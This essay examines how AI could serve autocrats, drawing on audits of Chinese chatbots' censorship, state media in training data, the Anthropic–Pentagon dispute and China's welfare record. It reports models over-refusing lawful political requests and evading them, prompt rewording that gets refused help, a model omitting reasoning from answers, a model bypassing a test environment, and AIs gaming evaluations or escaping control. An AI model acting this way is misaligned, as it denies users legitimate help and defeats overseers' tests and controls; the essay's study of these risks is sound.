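Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can give a ruler a less accurate picture of his country. Officials whose careers depend on good figures adjust them, and software trained on the adjusted figures repeats the errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials under-report unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. The companies that sell the software may also overstate its reliability.

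The software can then reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose two districts are equally loyal, but the police distrust one and send three quarters of their patrols there. They will make about three quarters of their arrests there too. Software trained on the arrests will rate that district three times as disloyal as the other and recommend the same patrols next year. In a democracy a journalist or an opposition politician might expose the error, but an autocrat has usually silenced such people.

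Farrell later called the essay's boldest statements "plausibility claims" and thinks Yang's work supports a similar argument. But Yang's evidence is about censorship software and does not show that any ruler has made a worse decision because of AI.

Surveillance can also correct false reports. Weber describes how China's leaders hope to see events for themselves through cameras and sensors, without relying on officials who play down riots and exaggerate successes. Hebei province already shares an AI system with neighbouring Beijing, while news from Tibet still passes through layers of bureaucrats. Watching events directly is politically risky for the Party, which has long let people blame local officials for their troubles. If the central government can see everything, citizens may ask why it does nothing about their complaints.

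A superintelligence could remove most of the distortion that officials cause. It could count crops from satellite pictures, compare a governor's figures with electricity use, and send patrols at random to both districts to check whether they really differ, so the ruler would have no excuse for believing a false report.

An obedient superintelligence might not correct a ruler's own false beliefs. Suppose he is wrongly certain that the people of one district are traitors. The machine would tell him the truth if he asked, but he might only ask it to find the traitors. Today a ruler's false beliefs can lead to a lost war, a failed harvest or his removal from office. If the superintelligence kept the economy growing and the borders safe, he could keep his false belief about the district for the rest of his life, and only the people who lived there would suffer for it.

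## Whose line today's AI models follow

A chatbot has to answer questions about the state it operates in, and its answers can show whose wishes its developers built in. Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, train it further to shape its answers, and can add filters to the finished product. A government can influence all three stages, and China's has done so by law.

### China's rules for chatbots

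The Chinese government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They also forbid content that incites subversion or harms "the nation's image". As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before releasing it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counted 611 services registered by November 2025.

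These content rules protect the state and the socialist system and do not name any leader. They apply only to services for the public in China, according to the English text in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). An AI the leadership kept for its own use would not have to follow them.

A testing standard gives companies a way to check their compliance with the measures. The February 2024 version, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists more than 30 risks. Some threaten users, such as leaks of personal data and biased algorithms. Others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. A national standard replaced it in November 2025. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, a model must give acceptable answers to at least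 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it ought to refuse. The standard is officially a recommendation, but the regulator can make it binding in practice by using it in assessments. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives the final text. CSET doubts the state can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so fiercely.

The regulator also checks models after release. Pan and Xu report that during a campaign from April to July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for political content. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

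### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many were about events that censors had removed from social media, or dissidents whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused less than 3%.

When a model refuses to answer, users know that something is missing, but they may not notice a false answer. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM, however, were wrong only about 8% of the time, similar to the American models.

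The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Regulation is a likely cause, though Pan and Xu could not prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare its reasoning with its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. It returned an error or a blank for only 12 of them. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither result occurred with 20 unrelated topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

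Counting words is a crude test, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. Qiu and colleagues therefore also had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning. These mentioned oversight, the law and the media more often than R1's own answers did, so R1's reasoning contained information that was missing from its answers. A ruler with access to the reasoning could see this information even if his subjects could not.

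### Criticism and organising

Chinese models refuse to help with political activity in China more often than with the same activity elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each had three versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in invented cities. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the organiser of the same petition in China to official channels.

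The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they involved organising other people. The table shows how often the Chinese models refused.

| | Supports the government | Criticises the government |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses an opinion | 24% | 42% |
| Organises other people | 54% | 66% |

The models refused more than half of the requests to rally people in support of the government. Concern for the government's reputation alone would not explain these refusals. Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that the state tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could bring people together. The models' refusals seem to fit a similar pattern, perhaps because any crowd that can organise might later turn against the regime.

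The models were stricter than that research suggests, since they also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Confusion does not explain these refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly identified such criticism as involving no organising 95% of the time. Companies may make their models refuse too much because the regulator punishes them for allowing forbidden content but not for blocking harmless content. This harms the ruler, who learns from complaints where his officials are failing.

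In Chinese, the models treated domestic and foreign requests more alike, and 23% of their answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these evasive answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an August audit of models that interpret images, reports a similar shift from refusing requests to reframing them.

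American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Chinese law does not explain those refusals, so some of the Chinese models' caution may have other causes, such as the text they were trained on.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence models it does not regulate by filling the internet with its own version of events. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.6% of the collection, closely matched such articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

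Waight and colleagues tested the effect of this text by giving an American model, Llama 2, additional training on it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after 64,000 articles the retrained version called China a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

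They then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Reviewers who did not know which language each answer came from found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language, models tended to praise the government more in that language than in English where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on newer models and found the same pattern. They had also memorised far more state-media phrases. Of nine recent models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

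Each result could have an innocent explanation. For instance, people who write in Chinese may think better of their government, and the companies do not publish their training data. But the Llama experiment shows that scripted news can have this effect, and the other results are what one would expect if it did.

AI models may be more exposed to state media in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web text available for training in Uyghur, though that figure includes state media from many countries. Developers can filter out such material, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer removed Russian state propaganda from its training data.

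An autocrat's engineers might not correct for his propaganda in a model's training data, and the model might then mislead him too. It could repeat years of his own propaganda to him without anyone having ordered it to flatter him. A superintelligence would be less likely to believe the propaganda because it could check it against other evidence.

### Russian and Gulf models

There is less research on models from other autocracies. In late 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models, now old, to describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable their own descriptions were (*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, 2026). Models questioned in Russian described people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union relatively favourably. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, described people known for supporting human rights, equality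 or minorities less favourably than models from elsewhere did.

These comparisons with other models do not show that a Gulf ruler asked for anything. A model that learned from conservative Arabic texts might give the same answers. In Russia, the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions in Russian about political figures, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). Some models in that study refused only because they did not recognise the name.

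### The leader and the ordinary user

Researchers have measured AI models' loyalty to the state's account of events fairly well, at least for China, but they know less about models' loyalty to a particular leader. Waight and colleagues asked models real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which major American models often refused to criticise Xi but readily criticised leaders of democracies.

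Neither result shows loyalty to Xi personally, because praise for him is part of the state's official line. A better test would ask a model to help Xi overrule the rest of the Politburo, and then to help the Politburo remove him. None of these audits did that, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a Chinese superintelligence would favour the ruler or the elite.

The third group is ordinary people who want help with an illness or a contract. *DeepSeek for healthcare* (Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this case, with 12 questions about health policy. DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp praised the state in every answer about China. When asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi, it defended the suppression of parents who had protested. It also preferred a medical school applicant who supported the Communist Party to an equally qualified one with different views. The bias had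 grown since the earlier DeepSeek-v3, which gave more balanced answers to four of the questions.

Twelve questions are a small sample, and all of them touched on politics or government policy. Anibal and colleagues warn that such a model might recommend a domestic drug over a better foreign one, or discourage a patient from complaining about a state hospital, but they tested neither case. Qiu and colleagues found no clear censorship on science and technology. A model could well give a farmer excellent advice about his diabetes but poor advice about suing the official who took his land, because the lawsuit might cause the state political trouble and treating his diabetes would not.

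### Refusing the controller

In all these audits, the models refused requests from the public. A chatbot that refuses to help a user with a petition may be doing what its developer and the state want. To protect the population, a model would sometimes have to refuse the people who control it.

Many models refuse to help with a dictator's work when asked directly. Liu and colleagues tested requests about subjects such as military coups, election rigging and ethnic persecution. For a separate set of 144 such requests, a program reworded each refused request up to 64 times to get help with the same task. In preliminary results, the Chinese models then complied with about 75% of the requests they had first refused in English. Claude and Gemini complied much less often. But even a model that resists rewording offers little protection against a controller, who can retrain it or order a new one.

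Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which the company calls a constitution, is meant to make Claude refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab, even if Anthropic asks. Like Arendt, Anthropic starts from rulers' need for other people's cooperation. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" a power grab requires, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly.

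An established autocracy would do badly on these tests even if its own laws permitted everything the ruler did. But because Claude is also supposed to accept human oversight, Anthropic could train the refusal out. The document covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Such a refusal therefore depends on the developer continuing to want it and the state continuing to allow it.

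### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has tried to overcome such limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

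The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument is a serious one, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work in battle, and a supplier that can alter it might change or disable it at a critical moment. The government also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, so Congress and the courts may be better placed than a supplier to limit what the army does. A company that could veto a government's use of the most powerful AI would have power without having been elected.

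Neither disputed use was a seizure of power, and a single case cannot show how governments in general would behave. Still, a government that faces elections and independent courts would not accept two limits from a supplier. An autocrat would have the same military reasons to object, and a personal interest in a machine that would act against his rivals. A Chinese developer that resisted would need the regulator's approval to release its products and could hardly expect a court to protect it. An autocrat would therefore probably get a superintelligence without such limits, if his engineers could build one that obeyed.

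### Censorship and obedience

China's censored chatbots show that a state can get companies to build its preferences into their products, but not that a Chinese superintelligence would be loyal to the Party. Censorship rules specify what the public may hear, while loyalty concerns whose orders a machine carries out. A model could follow the censorship rules and still disobey the ruler, or obey the ruler perfectly without being censored.

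Censorship also requires much less reliable AI than guarding a ruler does. A chatbot can pass China's test while answering 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to refuse. That may be good enough for a censor, because most people give up when information becomes hard to find. A ruler could not rely on robot guards that disobeyed one order in 20, or that changed sides when someone reworded the order.

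The methods might not work on a superintelligence either. Developers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions because they know which answers they want. A superintelligence would make plans that its engineers could not fully judge, and it might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Better training could solve these problems, but success at making a model avoid the subject of Liu Xiaobo is little evidence that it will.

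Training a model to hide things from the public could make it less trustworthy to the ruler. Anibal and colleagues point to "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. It is unknown whether training a model to censor political topics has this effect. If it did, a superintelligence that had learned to mislead the public about a famine might also mislead the ruler about it.

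## The Chinese state's record, statements and outside judgements

China's best AI models trail the leading American ones by some months, and no other autocracy is close, so if an autocrat ever commands a superintelligence, he may well be Chinese. The record of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party shows whom they have helped when they had money to spare, and how they have treated people who could not stop them. It can't show how they would govern if they no longer needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, because they have always needed them.

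### Poverty and common prosperity

The fall in poverty is the best evidence that ordinary people would share the gains. The World Bank and a research centre of China's State Council calculated in 2022 that the number of Chinese living on less than $1.90 a day had fallen by almost 800 million in four decades, about three quarters of the worldwide decline. Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns* that the progress is tangible for most citizens in housing, health care, schooling and jobs.

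Economic growth produced most of these gains. After 1978 farmers could sell more of their own crops, and factories later hired hundreds of millions of villagers. The state wanted those factories and needed healthy, literate people to work in them, so this part of the record mainly shows how a government treats a population that is useful to it.

Xi's own anti-poverty campaign is more informative. In 2012 officials counted 99 million people below the rural poverty line, many of them in mountain villages that added little to the economy and threatened nobody. Over the next eight years the Party sent more than 3 million officials to work in villages, moved 9.6 million people to new homes and spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan. That was about 16,000 yuan per poor person, and roughly 1% of all government spending in those years. In February 2021 Xi announced that nobody remained below the line. This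 supports Herd's view that rulers will help people when it costs them little. Xi may also have had a personal motive, since he spent seven years of his youth in a poor village, and that kind of motive could persist even if the villagers were no longer useful.

The success was more modest than the announcement suggests. The poverty line was about $2.30 a day, which is low for a country with China's income. By the World Bank's standard for upper-middle-income countries, $6.85 a day, roughly one person in six was still poor around 2020. In May 2020 the prime minister, Li Keqiang, said that 600 million people had monthly incomes of only about 1,000 yuan ($140). Local officials' careers also depended on reporting success, so some figures may overstate the progress.

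In August 2021 Xi made "common prosperity" a priority in a speech that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published that October. He said that wealth should not belong to a few people, but he also rejected equal incomes for all. Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan to the cause and Alibaba pledged 100 billion, at a time when regulators were punishing technology companies. A Chinese leader can evidently get money from the rich when he wants it. But the campaign did little to change how wealth and income were distributed. The government authorised trials of a property tax in October 2021 and postponed them five months later. The official Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person receives all of it, was 0.462 in 2015 and 0.467 in 2022.

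The New York Times reported that in 2026 the authorities publicised rulings in favour of workers whom AI had replaced. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract that a major change in circumstances has made impossible to carry out. Judges and arbitrators held that adopting AI is a business decision, not such a change. In a Hangzhou case, AI had taken over a man's work at a technology company. The company offered him another job at 40% less pay, then dismissed him when he refused it. The court found the dismissal unlawful.

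The rulings slow the loss of jobs and suggest that officials worry about public anger over AI. The cost falls on employers rather than the state, and the rulings protect only people who already have jobs. If judges side with these workers because the Party fears unrest, the workers could lose that protection once unrest was no longer a threat.

### The warning against "welfarism"

Xi also said in his 2021 speech that even when China is more developed and the state has more money, it must not promise excessive security and must avoid the trap of a "welfarism" that supports lazy people.

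China pays very little to old people who never had a formal job. In 2025 the national minimum pension for villagers and for townspeople without jobs was 143 yuan a month. The table compares it with basic pensions in three other middle-income countries. The figures are approximate. Brazil and South Africa pay these pensions only to the poor.

| | Basic pension per month, 2025 | As a share of output per head |
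|---|---|---|
| China | $20 | 2% |
| Mexico | $165 | 14% |
| South Africa | $130 | 24% |
| Brazil | $270 | 31% |

Local governments add to the Chinese pension, but the average is still just over $30 a month. Retired company employees average more than 3,000 yuan ($420) a month, and retired officials get roughly twice that. They and their employers paid more in, which explains part of the gap. The rest fits selectorate theory, since the people whose support matters most to the Party get the most.

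The state could afford to pay higher pensions. About 180 million people receive the basic pension, so paying each of them an extra 800 yuan a month would cost 1.7 trillion yuan a year, or 1.2% of output. China's leaders have preferred to invest in railways, factories and weapons. Households consume only about 40% of what the country produces, against more than 60% in the other three countries.

If Xi keeps benefits low because he wants growth and fears that handouts discourage work, a superintelligence would remove his reasons, because machines would do the work and even enormous investments would leave plenty to spare. But he may also believe that hardship is good for people, and more wealth would not change that belief. He has urged the young to "eat bitterness", a Chinese phrase for enduring hardship. His remark about a richer future also suggests this belief, though he was surely picturing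 a country that still needed people to work. Policy has softened a little since then. From 2025 the state has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, though it wants more births in return.

### Xinjiang and Hong Kong

From 2017 the Chinese state held Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, in camps that it called vocational training centres. In 2018 members of a United Nations committee cited reports that the camps held as many as a million people. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects this. It says that the centres prevented terrorism after a series of deadly attacks, and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019.

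Xinjiang also gives some idea of what happens when police act on slight evidence from software. According to a leaked official bulletin, which Beijing calls a fabrication, a data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the centres and arrested another 706. The officials can hardly have had time to check whether each of these people was dangerous.

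Official statistics also show that the birth rate in Xinjiang fell by almost half, from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the national rate fell by less than a fifth. Officials attribute the drop to later marriage and uniform enforcement of birth limits. The UN human rights office found credible signs that the enforcement was coercive.

Uyghurs are under 1% of China's population. The anti-poverty campaign reached their villages too, so the same state raised families' incomes and locked up their relatives. This fits the objection to Herd that a ruler can wish his people well on balance and still persecute a minority. A superintelligence might relieve the Party's fear of attacks, but it would not remove the Party's wish to make Uyghurs more like the Han majority, and it would make assimilating them easier.

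Hong Kong shows what can happen to a promise once the leverage behind it is gone. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China agreed that the city would keep its freedoms and its own system for 50 years after 1997. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law. In 2021 it cut the number of directly elected legislators from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and introduced a committee to vet every candidate. Courts have since jailed dozens of opposition politicians. Beijing says that it restored order and that Britain has no say in the city's affairs.

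In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was 18% the size of mainland China's, and by 2020 it was under 3%. The protests prompted the crackdown, but by then Beijing had much less to lose from it. Most people in Hong Kong still live well, and life expectancy there is among the highest in the world. A population that accepted a promise of generous treatment from a ruler about to automate the economy could end up in a similar position, comfortable but unable to enforce the promise.

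### Xi and the people around him

Members of the elite have not been safe either. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In October 2022 six officers joined Xi on the commission that commands the armed forces, and by January 2026 the Party had expelled or begun investigating five of them. The official charges mostly concerned corruption, but the army's newspaper also accused the latest two of undermining Xi's authority over the military.

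Xi still has to replace the generals he removes, whereas a ruler with enough robot soldiers would not need to. One of Xi's closest allies heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which suggests that Xi or people he had picked would control a Chinese superintelligence. That is a guess, because nobody outside the leadership knows who could give it orders.

### Human control, and by which humans

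Chinese officials have been planning for disobedient AI since at least 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that the internet regulator released that year. The regulator wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that the world must ensure AI "always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

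*Qiushi* went further in November 2026 with an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. The essay does not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

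The *Qiushi* essay discusses who should benefit from AI only in terms of countries. It objects that a few rich states own most of the world's large models and asks for computing power and training for poorer countries. It does not discuss who within a country should command an AI, so "human control" could mean control by voters, by the Politburo or by one man. If the user has the final say and the user is the ruler, a superintelligence that obeys the ruler would satisfy the official principle.

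According to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI in September, including one to the security of the political regime. As an example of that risk, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes networks of AI accounts that could produce persuasive, human-sounding posts so cheaply that they threaten the Party's leadership. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks people using AI to tear society apart are a more immediate worry for Beijing than rogue machines, which would mean the Party sees part of its own population as the more immediate danger.

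The political scientist Victor Shih has argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with power that it would treat an AI it could not control as a threat, and he expects it to watch closely for one. In 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong drew from this the odd conclusion that people who think worse of the Party's hunger for power have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue superintelligence. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) likewise holds that China's race for AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

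Shih's account of the motive is convincing, but the motive does not guarantee success. The LessWrong writer worries that officials posted to AI companies might ignore a fault or patch it superficially, because nobody wants to be the troublemaker who delays the work. An engineer who found something alarming could safely tell only superiors, who might not want to hear it. Chinese conduct so far also doesn't suggest much fear. Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down, and the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment.

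If the Party did keep control of a superintelligence, everyone in China would be safer from an AI pursuing its own goals, but no safer from the people giving it orders. Those people could use the switch meant for a rogue AI to shut down one that refused to clear a village of its residents.

### A forecast of comfort without change

An Australian essayist in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, has imagined a future in which the Party controls a superintelligence and dominates the world. The forecast is opinion, and the essayist judges societies mainly by how well people's lives go, giving little weight to democracy or rights for their own sake.

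The essayist expects most people to live fairly well, because a superintelligence could run a planned economy without another Great Leap Forward. Daily life might also become freer. The Party polices speech partly because it fears losing power, and it would have less reason to do so if everyone knew that revolt was impossible and tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent. The essayist also gives the persecution of minorities little weight because nearly everyone in such a future would be culturally Han Chinese. A mostly Han population would raise the average quality of life without making any Uyghur better off.

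The essayist expects this future to lack moral and political progress. Over recent centuries people have come to take more account of peasants, women, minorities and animals, and the essayist thinks most of these ideas arose in the West. A handful of leaders with permanent power would be less likely to adopt new ones, so people might stay comfortable forever in a society that could have been far better. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is much more open to new ideas, which suggests that the political system makes China less open. The essayist therefore still prefers an American lead.

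The prediction of looser control is uncertain, as the essayist admits, because entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed. For example, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered China's score from 15 out of 100 in its 2017 report to 9 in its 2021 report, although no organised opposition was close to threatening the Party. The best counterexample is China in the decades after Mao died, when the Party let people trade, travel and choose their jobs. Bequelin writes that personal freedoms expanded immensely, while the authorities still forbade any independent organising. But the Party wanted economic growth, and freer people produced it. Rulers who could get growth from machines would not need to loosen control for that reason.

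The essayist also concedes that free speech is worth less if it can change nothing. It would still have some value, because people who can joke about the leader, publish an honest novel or complain about a clinic without fear are better off than people who can't. A well-meaning ruler might even repair the clinic, but people couldn't use speech to protect themselves from him.

A reader on LessWrong suggested that the Party might instead use AI to enforce loyalty and conformity better than human officials can. Once repression took almost no effort or money, Xi or a successor might continue it out of only a slight dislike of criticism. The hope for looser control assumes that the Party represses people only as far as it needs to.

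### Whether an American system would share more

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025), a LessWrong post, asks why so many people assume that American control of advanced AI would be better than Chinese control. One respondent expected China to share more, arguing that American wages have stagnated while the rich have grown richer, and that the Party keeps its capitalists in check. Another thought the evidence was mixed, because Xi seems to believe in parts of the socialist ideal but opposes "welfarism" and prefers to fight a slump by subsidising strategic industries instead of helping households. This respondent had more faith in elections, which would give Americans several chances to change course after machines took their jobs.

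The LessWrong writer who discussed Shih also considered the question in 2026 and ended up ambivalent. The United States has been the world's largest economy for decades and shares its wealth very unequally, so an American superintelligence might entrench an oligarchy. The writer still leaned slightly towards American control, calling it the better of two bad options.

These are opinions, mostly from people who claim no expertise on China. The pension figures give little support to the idea that China shares more. In 2025 the United States paid its poorest old people up to $967 a month, about 13% of output per head, compared with 2% for China's minimum pension. But American politicians have to win votes, and many pensioners vote. If a president with a superintelligence no longer had to win elections, the argument from elections would fail, and American pensions would be no better a guide to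 his behaviour than Chinese pensions are to Xi's.

### China and other autocracies

About three fifths of the people in closed autocracies live in China, so its leaders' choices matter a great deal, but few other autocrats resemble them. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, a capable civil service and a long habit of justifying its rule by economic development. A general who recently seized power in a poor state has none of these. Gulf monarchs already give their citizens far more than China gives its villagers, though Kuwait still excludes the Bidoon.

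Other autocrats may also depend on China for their AI. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, but ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. An autocrat who rented a superintelligence from Beijing would not fully control it, because Beijing could alter it or end his access. How his people were treated would then depend partly on what China's leaders wanted from his country, which might be stability, minerals or a naval base.
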